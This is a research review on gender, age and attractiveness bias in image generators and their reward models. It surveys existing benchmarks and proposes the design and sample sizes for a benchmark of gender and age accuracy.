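The average gap between a model's scores for women and men is a poor predictor of how much tuning on those scores will change the share of each in generated images. HPSv2.1 favours women only slightly, but tuning on it reduced the share of men more than tuning on the model built to favour women. This may be because tuning leads the generator to produce kinds of pictures that the test set doesn't contain, where the gap could be larger.

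Even the direction of the change isn't always predictable. T2V-Turbo-V1, another video generator in the study, was tuned with HPSv2.1 and two other models together. It showed men 92% of the time, compared with 88% for the generator it was based on. The other two models, or some other part of the tuning, must have outweighed any pull towards women from HPSv2.1.

Tuning also made gender more stable within each video. In 88.5% of videos made before tuning, the judges saw the same gender in every frame they checked. After tuning with HPSv2.0, this rose to 98.3%, but the generator also drew even fewer women.

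### Can a score override the prompt?

All of these shifts happened when the prompt didn't specify gender. Naming a gender or an age should prevent them, because most reward models also score how well the picture matches the prompt. But specifying attractiveness didn't prevent a shift when Mannering and colleagues asked three generators for "a photo of an unattractive face" and optimised the results with HPSv2.1. The average attractiveness of PixArt-α's faces, as estimated by a model trained on human ratings, rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The HPSv2.1 score also rose, even though the pictures now contradicted the prompt.

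Neither this study nor the one by Abdel Magid and colleagues included the same test with a prompt such as "a 60-year-old man". The effect might be weaker there, since "man" is more definite than "unattractive". When Mannering and colleagues replaced the generic caption with a longer one that a language model had written for each picture, the link between attractiveness and score usually weakened, and for ImageReward it disappeared.

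The researchers may already have the images needed for a better answer. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1, generated 5,000 faces after each round, and measured how attractive the faces were. Their prompts often described a person's gender and age, such as "This female is a young adult", so comparing each face with its prompt would show whether tuning had made the generator less accurate on either.

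Keeping only the highest-scoring of several pictures could also change the wrong-gender rate. Suppose a generator gets 2% of requests wrong for each gender, and a program keeps the highest-scoring of every four pictures. Suppose the score ignores the prompt and puts women 0.6 standard deviations above men, which is the size of HPSv2.0's gap but in the opposite direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, the rate rises to about 3.4% on requests for men and falls to about 1% on requests for women. A score that penalises the wrong gender would reduce both rates. Real reward models probably combine the two effects, and these studies don't show which is stronger.

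### "They were never meant to check demographics"

Developers could reply that a reward model measures quality and match to the prompt, so nobody should expect it to account for who is in the picture. This is clearly fair for a landscape. It is also partly fair for "a nurse", because a nurse in any single picture can be of any gender.

Developers also use these scores to choose between pictures. If a generator draws men and women equally often, and a program keeps the highest-scoring picture from each set of four using a score with the same gender gap as HPSv2.0, about 65% of the chosen pictures will show men. This can happen without anyone intending it, even when the prompt doesn't mention gender.

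Tuning with human preferences is also common. Mannering and colleagues examined the documentation of the 18 generators on a leaderboard for openly available models in August 2026. Ten had gone through some form of preference tuning, three hadn't, and the documentation for the other five was unclear. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) presents one such tuning method and acknowledges that a tuned generator may inherit or amplify biases from the reward model's training data.

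Scores can also affect a generator before tuning, when developers use them to select its training pictures. Developers trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected with the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) studied 1.2 billion pictures that had passed the predictor's lowest threshold. Researchers often use a stricter threshold of 6.5 to select high-quality pictures. Pictures whose captions mentioned women were more likely than average to pass this stricter threshold, while those whose captions mentioned men were less likely.

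Mannering and colleagues saw no clear pattern in the facial attributes that this predictor favours. But its scores rose with earrings (0.34) and fell with a moustache (−0.31), which fits what Taylor and colleagues found. We don't yet know whether the filter makes generators draw more women, because captions are an incomplete record of who is in a picture and neither study trained a generator with and without the filter.

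In *MJ-Bench*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested reward models, including CLIP, PickScore, HPSv2.1, ImageReward and many vision-language models, on pictures of people in 80 occupations and 60 fields of study. For each occupation or field, they varied the person's age, race and gender and expected the score to stay the same. CLIP gave the two pictures in a pair close enough scores in only 57.4% of pairs. Chen and colleagues argue that such tests matter because a generator can't be better aligned than its reward model allows. Their measures show how unequal the scores are, but not whether the scores favour men or women, or the young or the old.

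A correction after training is possible. Mannering and colleagues adjusted each score according to the estimated attractiveness of the face:

$$\hat{S} = S + \beta_0 A + \beta_1$$

Here $S$ is the original score and $A$ is the estimated attractiveness. The coefficients $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$ are chosen to make the new score as independent of attractiveness as possible while keeping it close to $S$. For HPSv3 on pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, the score's correlation with attractiveness fell from 0.33 to 0.09.

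Developers could apply the same method to perceived gender or apparent age, but they would need a judge to estimate these for every picture. If the judge rated women as younger than viewers do, the correction would also treat them as younger. Developers would also have to switch off the correction when the prompt names a gender or an age, because the score should then depend on whether the person in the picture matches the prompt.

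## What do existing benchmarks check about the people in generated images?

Most benchmarks of people in generated images count how many men and women a generator draws when the prompt leaves gender open. That doesn't show whether the generator would draw a man when asked for one. Other tests check whether the people match facts, such as who gets a disease, or use yes-or-no questions to check pictures against long prompts. BiasIG comes closest to measuring gender and age accuracy, because some of its prompts name a sex or an age, but it has only three age groups. Arena-T2I Hard includes questions about gender and age, but its score combines them with every other detail of the prompt, and GenEval 2 doesn't include people.

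### Counting men and women under neutral prompts

Early benchmarks were small. According to a comparison by Luo and colleagues, DALL-Eval (Cho, Zala and Bansal, 2023) had 252 prompts and covered four generators. HRS-Bench, from the same year, had 3,000 prompts and covered five. HEIM, a Stanford project also from 2023, tested 26 generators on 12 aspects of quality, and gender balance was a small part of one aspect. The generators they tested are now several years old, and newer audits have largely replaced these benchmarks.

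One of these is the Aymara Image Fairness Evaluation, which Contreras (2025), in *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models*, used on commercial generators. It works as follows:

1. Software writes 75 prompts for a person at work. Twenty-five are for stereotypically male jobs, 25 for stereotypically female jobs and 25 for jobs without a strong stereotype. None of them names a gender.
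2. Each generator makes one picture per prompt. Two of the 13 generators refused ten prompts between them, which left 965 pictures.
3. A judge decides whether the person in each picture is a man.
4. The share of men is compared with 50% and with labour statistics.

| Type of job | Men in the US workforce | Men in the pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypically male | 81.1% | 93.0% |
| No strong stereotype | 49.8% | 68.3% |
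| Stereotypically female | 17.0% | 22.5% |

Contreras concludes that the generators amplify stereotypes, but the figures support this only for the male jobs. For the female jobs, the pictures had a slightly higher share of men than the workforce, which made them slightly less stereotyped. (The paper's text gives the difference as 5.6 percentage points fewer men, which contradicts its own averages.) Men were overrepresented in all three types of job, so a general tilt towards men describes the results better.

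The judge agreed with a human rater on 135 of 140 pictures, or 96.4%. Most disagreements involved people whose gender was hard to see, for example because something covered the face. The judge could only answer "man" or "not a man", so it probably counted some of these people as not men. Such errors matter little compared with a 70-point gap between male and female jobs.

Contreras also gives each generator a fairness score:

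$$F = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3}\left(|p_m - 0.5| + |p_f - 0.5| + |p_n - 0.5|\right)$$

Here $p_m$, $p_f$ and $p_n$ are the shares of men in male, female and non-stereotypical jobs. The table shows three of the 13 generators.

| Generator | Male jobs | Non-stereotypical jobs | Female jobs | All jobs | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova Canvas | 64% | 44% | 37.5% | 48.6% | 0.78 |
| Runway Gen-4 | 96% | 40% | 4% | 46.7% | 0.32 |
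| GPT Image 1 | 96% | 88% | 16% | 66.7% | 0.21 |

Gen-4 drew men and women almost equally often overall, but only because it drew mostly men in stereotypically male jobs and mostly women in stereotypically female ones. The overall share also depends on which jobs are tested. *Newer Is Not Fairer* reported that 68.5% of GPT Image 1's people were men, close to the 66.7% here, but that audit covered only five jobs. A list with more nurses and fewer programmers would have given a lower figure.

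A generator that chose each person's gender by coin toss, regardless of the prompt, would get a perfect fairness score, but it would draw the wrong gender half the time when asked for a man or a woman. The evaluation can't detect this error because its prompts never specify a gender.

The results for single generators are rough, with at most 25 pictures per type of job. Contreras found no significant difference between Nova Canvas's male and female jobs, but the measured gap was 26.5 points, and the data fit a gap anywhere from almost zero to more than 50 points. Contreras also works for Aymara, which makes the software. Contreras hasn't published all the prompts, to keep developers from training on them, so outsiders can't repeat the test exactly.

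### BiasIG, with and without a gender in the prompt

BiasIG is much larger, with 47,040 prompts covering 179 occupations, 11 kinds of social relation and 12 pairs of opposite characteristics, such as rich and poor. Luo and colleagues generated eight pictures per prompt, or about 376,000 per generator. Some prompts are neutral ("a nurse"), while others name a sex, age group or race ("a male nurse"). A vision-language model, fine-tuned to recognise these attributes, labels the pictures.

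For neutral prompts, BiasIG follows DALL-Eval in comparing the people in the pictures with a target mix. Contreras aims for equal numbers of men and women, but Luo and colleagues use US labour statistics for occupations and world population figures for everything else. The score for one attribute is

$$S = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mathbf{p}\cdot\mathbf{q}}{\|\mathbf{p}\|\,\|\mathbf{q}\|} + 1\right)$$

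where $\mathbf{p}$ lists the shares of each group in the pictures and $\mathbf{q}$ the shares in the statistics. An exact match scores 1, which the paper writes as 100.

A generator can score high on this scale even if its images are severely skewed. If half the workers in a job are women and a generator draws only men, it still scores 85.4. The eight generators scored between 82.35 and 89.32, averaged over sex, race and age, so these scores don't show that any of them came close to the real mix.

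The choice of target can also reverse the ranking of two generators. In the United States, 87.3% of nurses are women. A generator that draws every nurse as a woman scores 99.5 on BiasIG's scale, while one that draws equal numbers of men and women scores 90.1. With Contreras's target, the second generator would get the best possible score and the first would get the worst. Neither target is wrong, but a developer who improves one score may lower the other.

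The prompts that name a sex or an age test something else, which is whether the generator draws what the user asked for. Here the score is the share of pictures that match:

$$S = \frac{N_{\text{correct}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

For sex, this measure equals 1 minus the wrong-gender rate, apart from the judge's errors and the pictures it discards. Luo and colleagues adapted it from HRS-Bench. They found that all eight generators did well on sex and worse on age, and that PixArt-Σ did best overall. Three faster versions of SDXL, trained to imitate the original in fewer steps, followed prompts less well than the original.

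All the generators had trouble with prompts for two people, such as a husband and wife of different races. These prompts state who should stand on the left so the judge can tell which person is which. The generators could produce a White husband with an East Asian wife but not an East Asian husband with a White wife, even though Luo and colleagues cite evidence that both kinds of couple are about equally common. A generator can evidently draw two people correctly and still fail when the prompt swaps their attributes.

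BiasIG's three age groups are too wide to show how well a generator follows a specific age in a prompt. It also discusses errors on men and women together, although Luo and colleagues have the labels to separate them, since the prompt already states the requested sex.

Two further results show why a benchmark should include both neutral and explicit prompts. With SDXL-Turbo, 50.94% of the people drawn for "tennis player" were women, but adding "South Asian" to the prompt lowered the share to 21.88%. Naming one attribute can change another that the user left open. Luo and colleagues also tested PreciseDebias, a method that rewrites prompts to make the people more varied. It raised Stable Diffusion 1.5's score on neutral prompts from 86.64 to 93.44, but they give no score for it on explicit prompts. The missing score matters because some debiasing methods tested by Zhao and colleagues made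 SDXL draw the wrong gender more than 40% of the time.

### When the facts settle who should appear

Some prompts imply a gender or an age without naming it. A picture of a patient with prostate cancer should nearly always show a man, usually an older one. For most diseases, though, no single picture is wrong, but the mix of genders and ages across many pictures can differ from that of real patients.

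In *Demographic inaccuracies and biases in the depiction of patients by artificial intelligence text-to-image generators*, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) used Adobe Firefly, Bing Image Generator, Meta Imagine and Midjourney to make 9,060 pictures of patients with 29 diseases. Twelve people recorded each patient's apparent sex, age, weight, and race or ethnicity, and the researchers compared the results with epidemiological data. The generators often failed to match the real distributions of sex and age, and they overrepresented White people and people of normal weight.

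Using human raters is a strength, because no automatic judge could distort the results. With about 78 pictures for each disease and generator, a share of men near 50% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The sample is large enough to reveal when a disease that mostly affects women is shown mostly in men, but too small to detect small differences.

Ages are harder to compare, because the medical data contain real ages, while the raters judged how old people looked. Viewers tend to underestimate the ages of old adults, so a gap of about five years between the pictures and the medical data wouldn't prove that the generator draws elderly patients too young.

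Historical scenes pose a similar problem, and attempts to increase diversity can make it worse. In February 2024, Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people after users found that the chatbot drew German soldiers of 1943 as Black and Asian people and popes as women. Google said it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and hadn't allowed for prompts where a range was clearly wrong.

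A benchmark that only rewards an even mix would have scored those pictures well. Checking them against the prompt wouldn't have revealed the error either, because "a pope" doesn't specify a gender, so the pictures have to be compared with the historical record.

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (2024), by Wan, Wu and colleagues, tests this conflict with a benchmark of 756 fact-checked cases. Adding an instruction to be diverse made DALL-E 3 show more genders and racial groups, but made the people less historically accurate. The researchers reduced the problem by having a language model consider or look up who took part in an event, then adding this information to the prompt.

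The conflict also affects how we read the Aymara results. Contreras thinks the more balanced generators most likely rewrite prompts or filter pictures to get a more varied mix. If Nova Canvas got its high fairness score this way, it might do worse on prompts about historical groups, or even on prompts that name a gender, and the evaluation included neither kind.

### Thirty questions about one picture

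Prompt-following benchmarks check a picture against everything the user asked for. Many do so by splitting the prompt into small questions for a vision-language model. An early example, *TIFA* (2023), had 4,000 prompts and 25,000 questions. Ban, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Arena-T2I Hard*, collected much harder prompts from a public website where people compare generators. They chose 310 prompts that were especially long and detailed, and scored pictures in four steps:

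1. A language model, Gemini 3 Pro, splits the prompt into yes-or-no questions, about 30 on average.
2. It also records which questions depend on others. "Is the cat red?" depends on "Is there a cat in the image?"
3. A vision-language model, Gemini 3 Flash, answers the questions. A "no" also counts as a "no" for every question that depends on it.
4. The score is the share of questions answered "yes".

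The best of 11 commercial generators, Gemini 3 Pro Image, scored 0.855, and the worst, Ideogram 3, scored 0.523.

For at least nine of the first 22 prompts in the published list, one of the first three questions mentions gender. In seven of those nine, a single question covers both the person's gender and whether the person is in the image at all, as in "Is there a woman in the image?" Only one prompt has a separate question about gender, "Is the human female?", which depends on "Is there a human in the image?"

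The wording of the questions makes a large difference to the score. Suppose a prompt for a woman has 30 questions, 19 of them about her hair, clothes and pose, and the generator draws a man who matches every other detail. If those 19 questions depend on "Is there a woman in the image?", that question and all 19 fail, and the score is 0.33. If the person's gender is instead checked by a separate question that no others depend on, only that question fails and the score is 0.97. A judge that misclassifies a correctly drawn woman as a man would lower the score by the same amount.

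Some questions also combine age with gender, such as whether the image contains "an adult woman" or "a young adult female". A "no" could mean that the person is missing, has the wrong gender or looks the wrong age. Some prompts are more exact and describe a woman who is 36 or in her early twenties, but a yes-or-no answer can't show how many years too old or too young she looks.

Ban and colleagues report separate results for seven categories, including portraits, photorealistic pictures and text, but not for gender or age. Recraft V4 scored highest on portraits, with 0.881, compared with 0.835 for Gemini 3 Pro Image. The portrait questions also cover tattoos, jewellery, clothes and backgrounds, so these scores don't measure only how accurately the models draw people. In one portrait, Gemini 3 Pro Image missed about 17 of 74 details, including a lip ring and the exact words of a tattoo.

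The judge adds some uncertainty. On 1,810 questions about Stable Diffusion 3 pictures, Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a human annotator 93.0% of the time, but it and the next-best judge accepted 15 to 19% of the details the annotator had marked as missing. Gender is probably easier to judge than details such as which of eight hands holds a sword, but the paper doesn't give the judge's accuracy for each type of question. To count gender errors, someone would have to pick out the relevant questions and score them separately, which is possible because the full list is public.

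Checklists can also show whether training a generator on a reward model makes it follow prompts less closely. When Ban and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to raise its HPSv3 score, the model's checklist score fell by about 14%. It is unknown how much of that drop involved gender or age.

### Bicycles and cows, but no people

*GenEval 2*, by contrast, can't measure gender errors because its prompts don't mention people. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) built its 800 prompts from a fixed vocabulary of 20 animals and 20 things, with 18 colours, patterns and materials. One prompt is for "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows". The researchers do report results separately for objects, attributes, counts, positions and actions, and for prompts of different complexity.

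Human annotators judged that Gemini 2.5 Flash Image got 91.4% of the attributes right, but this figure doesn't measure how often it would get "man" or "60-year-old" right. A generator may have a strong default for what a nurse looks like, whereas it has no default for whether a cow is plastic. Many of the errors happened when a prompt gave different attributes to different objects. This finding may carry over to people, since a generator that mixes up the colours of two objects could also swap the genders of two people.

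The scoring method, Soft-TIFA, would be easy to apply to people. Templates produce one question for each part of the prompt, and a vision-language model gives the probability of each correct answer. These probabilities can be combined as an ordinary average or a geometric mean, and a single error lowers the geometric mean much more. For the prompt "a 60-year-old man working as a nurse", the probabilities might be 0.99 for the nurse, 0.99 for the age and 0.02 for the man. Their ordinary average is 0.67, which hides much of the error. Their geometric mean, the cube root of their product, is 0.27.

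Kamath and colleagues also show how a benchmark can become less accurate as generators improve. The original GenEval used an object detector and CLIP as judges. They had people check its results again and found that the automatic scores had fallen further and further behind:

| Generator | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6% | 77.0% |
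| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4% | 93.1% |

For example, the detector recognised a dining table in an old picture but not in a new one, because it had learned from photographs in which tables usually have chairs or people around them. Gender and age judges could have the same problem if newer generators draw faces that the judges classify poorly. A generator could then get better at drawing women while its measured error rate stayed the same.

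### The rates that are still missing

These tests also differ in what they do with a person whose gender isn't visible, so even their gender results aren't directly comparable.

| Test | Prompts that name a gender | Prompts that name an age | When gender is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contreras | none | none | the judge still has to answer man or not man |
| Luo and colleagues | many | three age groups | the judge tries again, then drops the picture |
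| Ban and colleagues | some, with no separate score | some, with no separate score | counts as a "no" |
| Kamath and colleagues | none | none | no people |

A recent study by Chakraborty and colleagues handles people whose gender is unclear better, by giving them a separate answer category. The study instructs its judge never to infer gender or age when describing a person's pose and surroundings, and asks about perceived gender in a separate question. This makes the judge's impression of gender less likely to influence the description. But the gender question is only one part of a study about how generators portray men and women, and there is no similar question about age.

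None of the four benchmarks in the table publishes separate rates for requested men drawn as women and requested women drawn as men. Chakraborty and colleagues separate the two for a sample of Stable Diffusion 3.5 pictures, in which Claude Sonnet 5.5 never labeled anyone as the opposite of the requested gender. Neither their study nor the four benchmarks give a signed age error in years. Sorting BiasIG's existing labels by the sex named in the prompt would be the quickest way to get both gender rates for more generators. Measuring the age error would require new prompts with exact ages, because a prompt for a "middle-aged" person gives no exact age to subtract from the apparent age.

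## What would a benchmark of gender and age accuracy need?

A benchmark of gender and age accuracy would need two tracks, one that scores generators and one that scores judges. Telling a wrong-gender rate of 1% from one of 2% would require about 2,300 pictures of men and 2,300 of women from each generator, nearly all from different prompts. People would also have to look at every picture the judge marks as wrong. No existing benchmark does this, so the design below is a proposal drawn from the evidence. Another team could reasonably choose different numbers.

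Image models already get nearly all simple prompts right, and scores could reward exaggerated signs of gender, so the benchmark's design has to account for both problems. Two other objections would apply to any design. The benchmark might improve software that classifies real people, and an image that correctly shows a woman can still put her in a stereotyped pose.

### Two tracks

In the generator track, every generator gets the same prompts. In the judge track, every judge labels the same fixed set of generated pictures. People have already recorded a perceived gender and an apparent age for each picture.

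*FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) is a similar benchmark for other kinds of error. It lists 27 ways in which a picture can fail its prompt, such as showing the wrong number of objects, and has 25 to 30 prompts for each. Five generators made more than 3,750 pictures, and a person marked each one as right or wrong. The same labels are used to score the generators and to measure how often a vision-language model notices an error. However, none of the 27 failures is a wrong gender or age, and 30 pictures are too few to measure rare errors. A generator that gets all 30 right could still have an error rate of up to 9.5%.

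For gender and age, the judge track could hold 6,000 pictures from five generators, each given 600 requests for a man and 600 for a woman. Five viewers would label each person as a man, a woman or "can't tell". Ten viewers from several countries would estimate the person's age in 2,000 of the pictures. That makes 50,000 answers, about twice the 23,226 that Kamath and colleagues collected to recheck the GenEval benchmark. Luo and colleagues already have 1,000 labelled pictures, but their labels use only three wide age groups.

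The benchmark would need at least 100 pictures of women drawn for "a man" and 100 of men drawn for "a woman". Ordinary generators rarely make these errors, so the organisers would have to use hard prompts and older generators to get enough of them. They would also have to collect pictures of people whose gender viewers can't make out, to test whether a judge guesses "man" when it should answer "can't tell".

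### Which people to request

| Set | Prompts | Pictures per generator |
|---|---|---|
| Adults in photographs | 230 jobs and everyday activities × 10 exact ages from 22 to 78 × man or woman | 4,600 |
| Illustrations | 430 per gender | 860 |
| Partly hidden faces, such as masks and helmets | 430 per gender | 860 |
| Appearance against type, such as men with long hair | 430 per gender | 860 |
| A man and a woman together, each with a job | 430 | 430 |
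| Ages 14 to 21 in ordinary settings | 100 per age and gender | 1,600 |
| Children aged 6, 8, 10 and 12 in ordinary settings | 50 per age and gender | 400 |

The total is 9,610 pictures. In the first set, every job appears with both genders and all ten ages, so combinations that go against stereotype come up without anyone selecting them. For example, a 62-year-old woman works as an electrician and a 26-year-old man looks after toddlers. If older people appeared only in some jobs, nobody could tell whether a generator had trouble with the age or with the job.

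Testing every combination of attributes soon becomes impractical. *StylisticBias* (2026), a study of how models react to people's appearance, crossed three age groups, two genders, five ethnicities and three body types, then sampled 500 people from the resulting 90 combinations. In this benchmark, crossing every prompt with seven ethnic groups would turn 4,600 prompts into 32,200. The organisers could instead assign one group to each prompt in rotation, which would give each group about 330 pictures of men and 330 of women.

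A prompt for a picture of two people needs to identify each person separately, as the prompts in *MultiBind* (2026) do. *MultiBind*, a benchmark for attaching attributes to the right person, describes scenes with several people as common and particularly challenging. A plain phrase such as "a woman on the left, working as a surgeon" is enough to identify a person. If the generator swaps the two people's jobs, the benchmark should record one swap rather than two gender errors.

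The benchmark's prompts show children only in everyday clothes and in places like classrooms, kitchens and bus stops. Prompts for young adults follow the same rule, because a generator may draw a requested 19-year-old as a 15-year-old. Testing whether a generator refuses to make sexual pictures of minors is a job for specialised safety teams, and a public benchmark shouldn't produce material for it.

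The benchmark would exclude requests for non-binary people from the wrong-gender rate, because appearance can't show whether someone is non-binary. Non-binary people could review those pictures separately.

### Borrowing from Poplar

Zou (2026), in *Poplar*, describes a pipeline for building collections of generated pictures of people, and much of it would suit a benchmark. It works in three stages:

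1. Specify. A program draws attributes such as age, clothing, activity and setting from lists with set frequencies, and checks each combination against compatibility rules. A language model then turns the combination into a prompt.
2. Render. A generator makes the picture. If the result is badly blurred, nearly grey or corrupt, the program tries again with a new seed and records the failed attempt.
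3. Inspect. A vision-language model checks the picture for defects and compares it with the prompt, including the person's gender presentation and age range. It records each mismatch, its severity and the visible evidence.

Choosing the attributes before writing the prompt is the most useful step. A language model that writes prompts without preset attributes tends to describe the same kinds of people repeatedly, and it is hard to see which kinds are missing.

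Zou had 11,765 pictures inspected and kept 9,401. A benchmark has to count pictures with the wrong gender, even though discarding them makes sense for a clean collection. Zou doesn't say how many of the 2,364 rejected pictures had a wrong gender or age, but the release includes the reasons for each rejection. Anyone could count these to get a rough error rate for Krea 2 Turbo, a 2026 generator.

The compatibility rules would also need changing. They sensibly cover age and setting, but they also cover gender and clothing. Zou acknowledges that the rules may underrepresent uncommon yet plausible combinations, and a benchmark needs those most. It could keep the rules on age and setting, which prevent images such as a six-year-old bank manager, and drop the rules on what men and women wear.

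Qwen3.5-27B both wrote Poplar's prompts and inspected the pictures, so a weakness in that model could affect both steps. Using fixed prompt templates and a different model as judge would avoid this. People would also have to label a sample, because Poplar's statistics use the requested ages, which nobody verified.

Zou's prompts describe how the photograph was taken, for example with a phone and direct flash, because plain descriptions tended to produce polished portraits. A benchmark could use prompts with and without these details and compare the error rates.

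### What to report

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Men drawn as women | share of requests for a man in which most viewers see a woman |
| Women drawn as men | share of requests for a woman in which most viewers see a man |
| Unclear | share of requests for each gender in which most viewers can't tell, or no answer has a majority |
| Signed and mean absolute age error | in years, for each gender and requested age |
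| Adults who look like minors | share of requests for ages 18 to 21 in which at least three of ten viewers guess under 18 |
| Minors who look like adults | share of requests for ages 14 to 17 in which at least eight of ten viewers guess 18 or over |

Keeping the unclear pictures separate lets users decide for themselves whether to count them as errors.

An automated judge may be unsure of someone's gender in a picture that is clear to human viewers. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) describes a way to handle a judge's uncertainty about text. It uses human labels to set a confidence threshold. When the judge's confidence falls below the threshold, it retrieves more information, and if its confidence is still too low, it passes the case to a person. The method limits the error rate only among the cases the judge decides itself. In a gender benchmark, people would label the pictures the judge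 couldn't decide, and a picture would count as unclear only if they were unsure too.

For the line at 18, people should estimate the ages in all 1,600 pictures, because even good estimators are off by two or three years at that age. The cut-off of three viewers in ten is deliberately cautious. A company might also want to show that the share of adults who look like minors is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) gives a test for this when the judge is imperfect. The test estimates the judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set and makes the pass mark stricter to allow for the uncertainty in those estimates.

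### How many pictures?

To compare two error rates, $p_1$ and $p_2$, each generator needs about

$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\;\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

pictures. The 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, so two equally good generators will seem different one time in twenty. The 0.84 sets the power at 80%, so the test will detect a real difference of this size four times in five. For 1% and 2%, the result is 7.84 × 0.0295 / 0.0001, or about 2,300. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes a similar calculation.

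| Error rates to tell apart | Pictures per generator, for each gender |
|---|---|
| 0.5% and 1% | 4,700 |
| 1% and 2% | 2,300 |
| 2% and 4% | 1,100 |
| 5% and 10% | 430 |

The harder sets have 430 pictures per gender because errors should be more common there. Measuring age errors takes fewer pictures than measuring gender errors. If age errors have a standard deviation of six years, the 230 pictures for each age and gender are enough to estimate the average signed error to within about 0.8 years.

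A perfect score on a small set proves little. If a generator makes no errors in 300 independent pictures, its true error rate could still be as high as 1%.

Both generators should get the same prompts, which makes the comparison more precise without requiring more pictures. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing two models prompt by prompt, because they tend to do poorly on the same prompts. If the two generators' errors had a correlation of 0.3, about 1,700 pictures from each would be enough to distinguish a 1% error rate from a 2% error rate.

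Breaking results down into many groups creates false alarms. Seven ethnic groups and two genders give 14 comparisons between any two generators. Even if the generators were equally good, there would be about an even chance that at least one comparison looked significant. A correction for multiple comparisons, which *evalci* also offers, deals with this.

### Why fifty pictures from one prompt count for less

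All these numbers assume that the pictures are independent, but pictures from the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose that a generator handles 19 of every 20 prompts perfectly and draws the wrong gender 20% of the time on the remaining one. Its overall error rate is 1%. For $N$ prompts with $K$ pictures each, Miller gives the variance of the measured rate as

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\operatorname{Var}(x) + \frac{\overline{\sigma^2}}{K}\right)$$

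where $\operatorname{Var}(x)$ is the variance of the error rate between prompts (0.0019 here) and $\overline{\sigma^2}$ the average variance between pictures from one prompt (0.008). More pictures per prompt shrink only the second term.

| How to spend 2,300 pictures | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2,300 prompts, one picture each | ±0.4 points |
| 575 prompts, four pictures each | ±0.5 points |
| 46 prompts, 50 pictures each | ±1.3 points |

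A researcher who treated the pictures as independent would report ±0.4 points in all three cases. Miller found the same problem in real tests of language models, where the correct standard error was up to three times as large as the simple one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

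The best gender results so far come from three generators that made no errors in tests by Chakraborty and colleagues. If the 1,000 pictures per gender were independent, the error rate would be below 0.3%. But they came from only 20 occupations, with 50 seeds each. If errors depend mainly on the occupation, these generators could still get gender wrong in up to 14% of all occupations.

Extra seeds reduce random noise. In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), using four pictures per prompt instead of one roughly halved the noise in a benchmark score, from 1.3 to 0.6 points for one generator and from 2.4 to 1.2 for another. The prompts stayed the same, so these figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Many seeds are most useful for following up a failure. Once a generator has drawn a woman for "a male dentist", another 50 pictures will show how often it makes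 that mistake.

The proposed set has one picture per prompt, but for each gender, ten prompts share the same job. If those ten pictures had a correlation of just 0.05, 2,300 pictures would give about as much precision as 1,600 independent ones. The margins of error should therefore be calculated by resampling whole jobs, as *A Calibrated Instrument* does with whole questions. If the budget grows, new jobs will add more precision than new ages or seeds.

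### Adding the judge's errors to the margin

A judge widens the margin further, even after a correction for its mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the variance of a corrected rate, which for a wrong-gender rate $w$ is approximately

$$\frac{1}{J^2}\left(\frac{w_{\text{obs}}(1-w_{\text{obs}})}{n} + (1-w)^2\,\frac{a_r(1-a_r)}{m_r} + w^2\,\frac{a_o(1-a_o)}{m_o}\right)$$

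The observed rate $w_{\text{obs}}$, the judge's accuracies $a_r$ and $a_o$, and $J$ are the same as in the correction. The judge labels $n$ pictures. To measure its accuracies, people labelled $m_r$ pictures that show the requested gender and $m_o$ that show the other.

For example, a generator might have a true error rate of 1%, and a judge might check 2,300 of its pictures. The judge is right about 99% of correctly drawn people and 95% of wrongly drawn ones, based on human labels for 1,000 correctly drawn people and 100 wrongly drawn ones. The margin is then ±0.9 points, compared with ±0.4 if people had labelled all 2,300 pictures. About two-thirds of the increase in variance comes from the middle term. Most of the rest comes from the first term, because the judge's false failures raise the reported rate to about 1.9%. Adding labels for correctly drawn people would therefore help more than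 adding labels for wrongly drawn ones. The paper's procedure for dividing up the labels, which starts with a small pilot of each kind, would lead to the same choice.

Labeling too few items of either kind is risky, though. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge whose accuracy on one kind of item was estimated from three human labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative.

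A way to narrow the margin with less work is to have people check every picture that the judge marks as wrong. In the example, the judge would mark about 45 of the 2,300 pictures, and about half of those would be fine. Checking all 45 removes these false failures, and dividing the confirmed error rate by $a_o$ accounts for the errors the judge missed. If the judge catches 95 of 100 known errors, the margin falls back to about ±0.4 points. The main reason to collect wrong pictures in the judge track is to measure how many errors the judge misses.

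Having people check the pictures marked as wrong matters even more when the judge is less accurate. With CLIP's accuracies from the comparison by Lyu and colleagues, telling a 1% error rate from a 2% one on requests for women would take about 20,000 pictures per generator without these checks, even if those accuracies were known exactly. With them, 2,300 pictures per generator would be enough, and people would have to check the 250 or so that CLIP marked as wrong.

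*EPIC* (2026), a paper on making generators follow prompts, used GPT-5.5 to recheck the 227 of its pictures that the original GenEval judge had failed. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of them met the requirements. But the checker was also a model, and it looked only at failures, so the audit doesn't show how many wrong pictures had passed.

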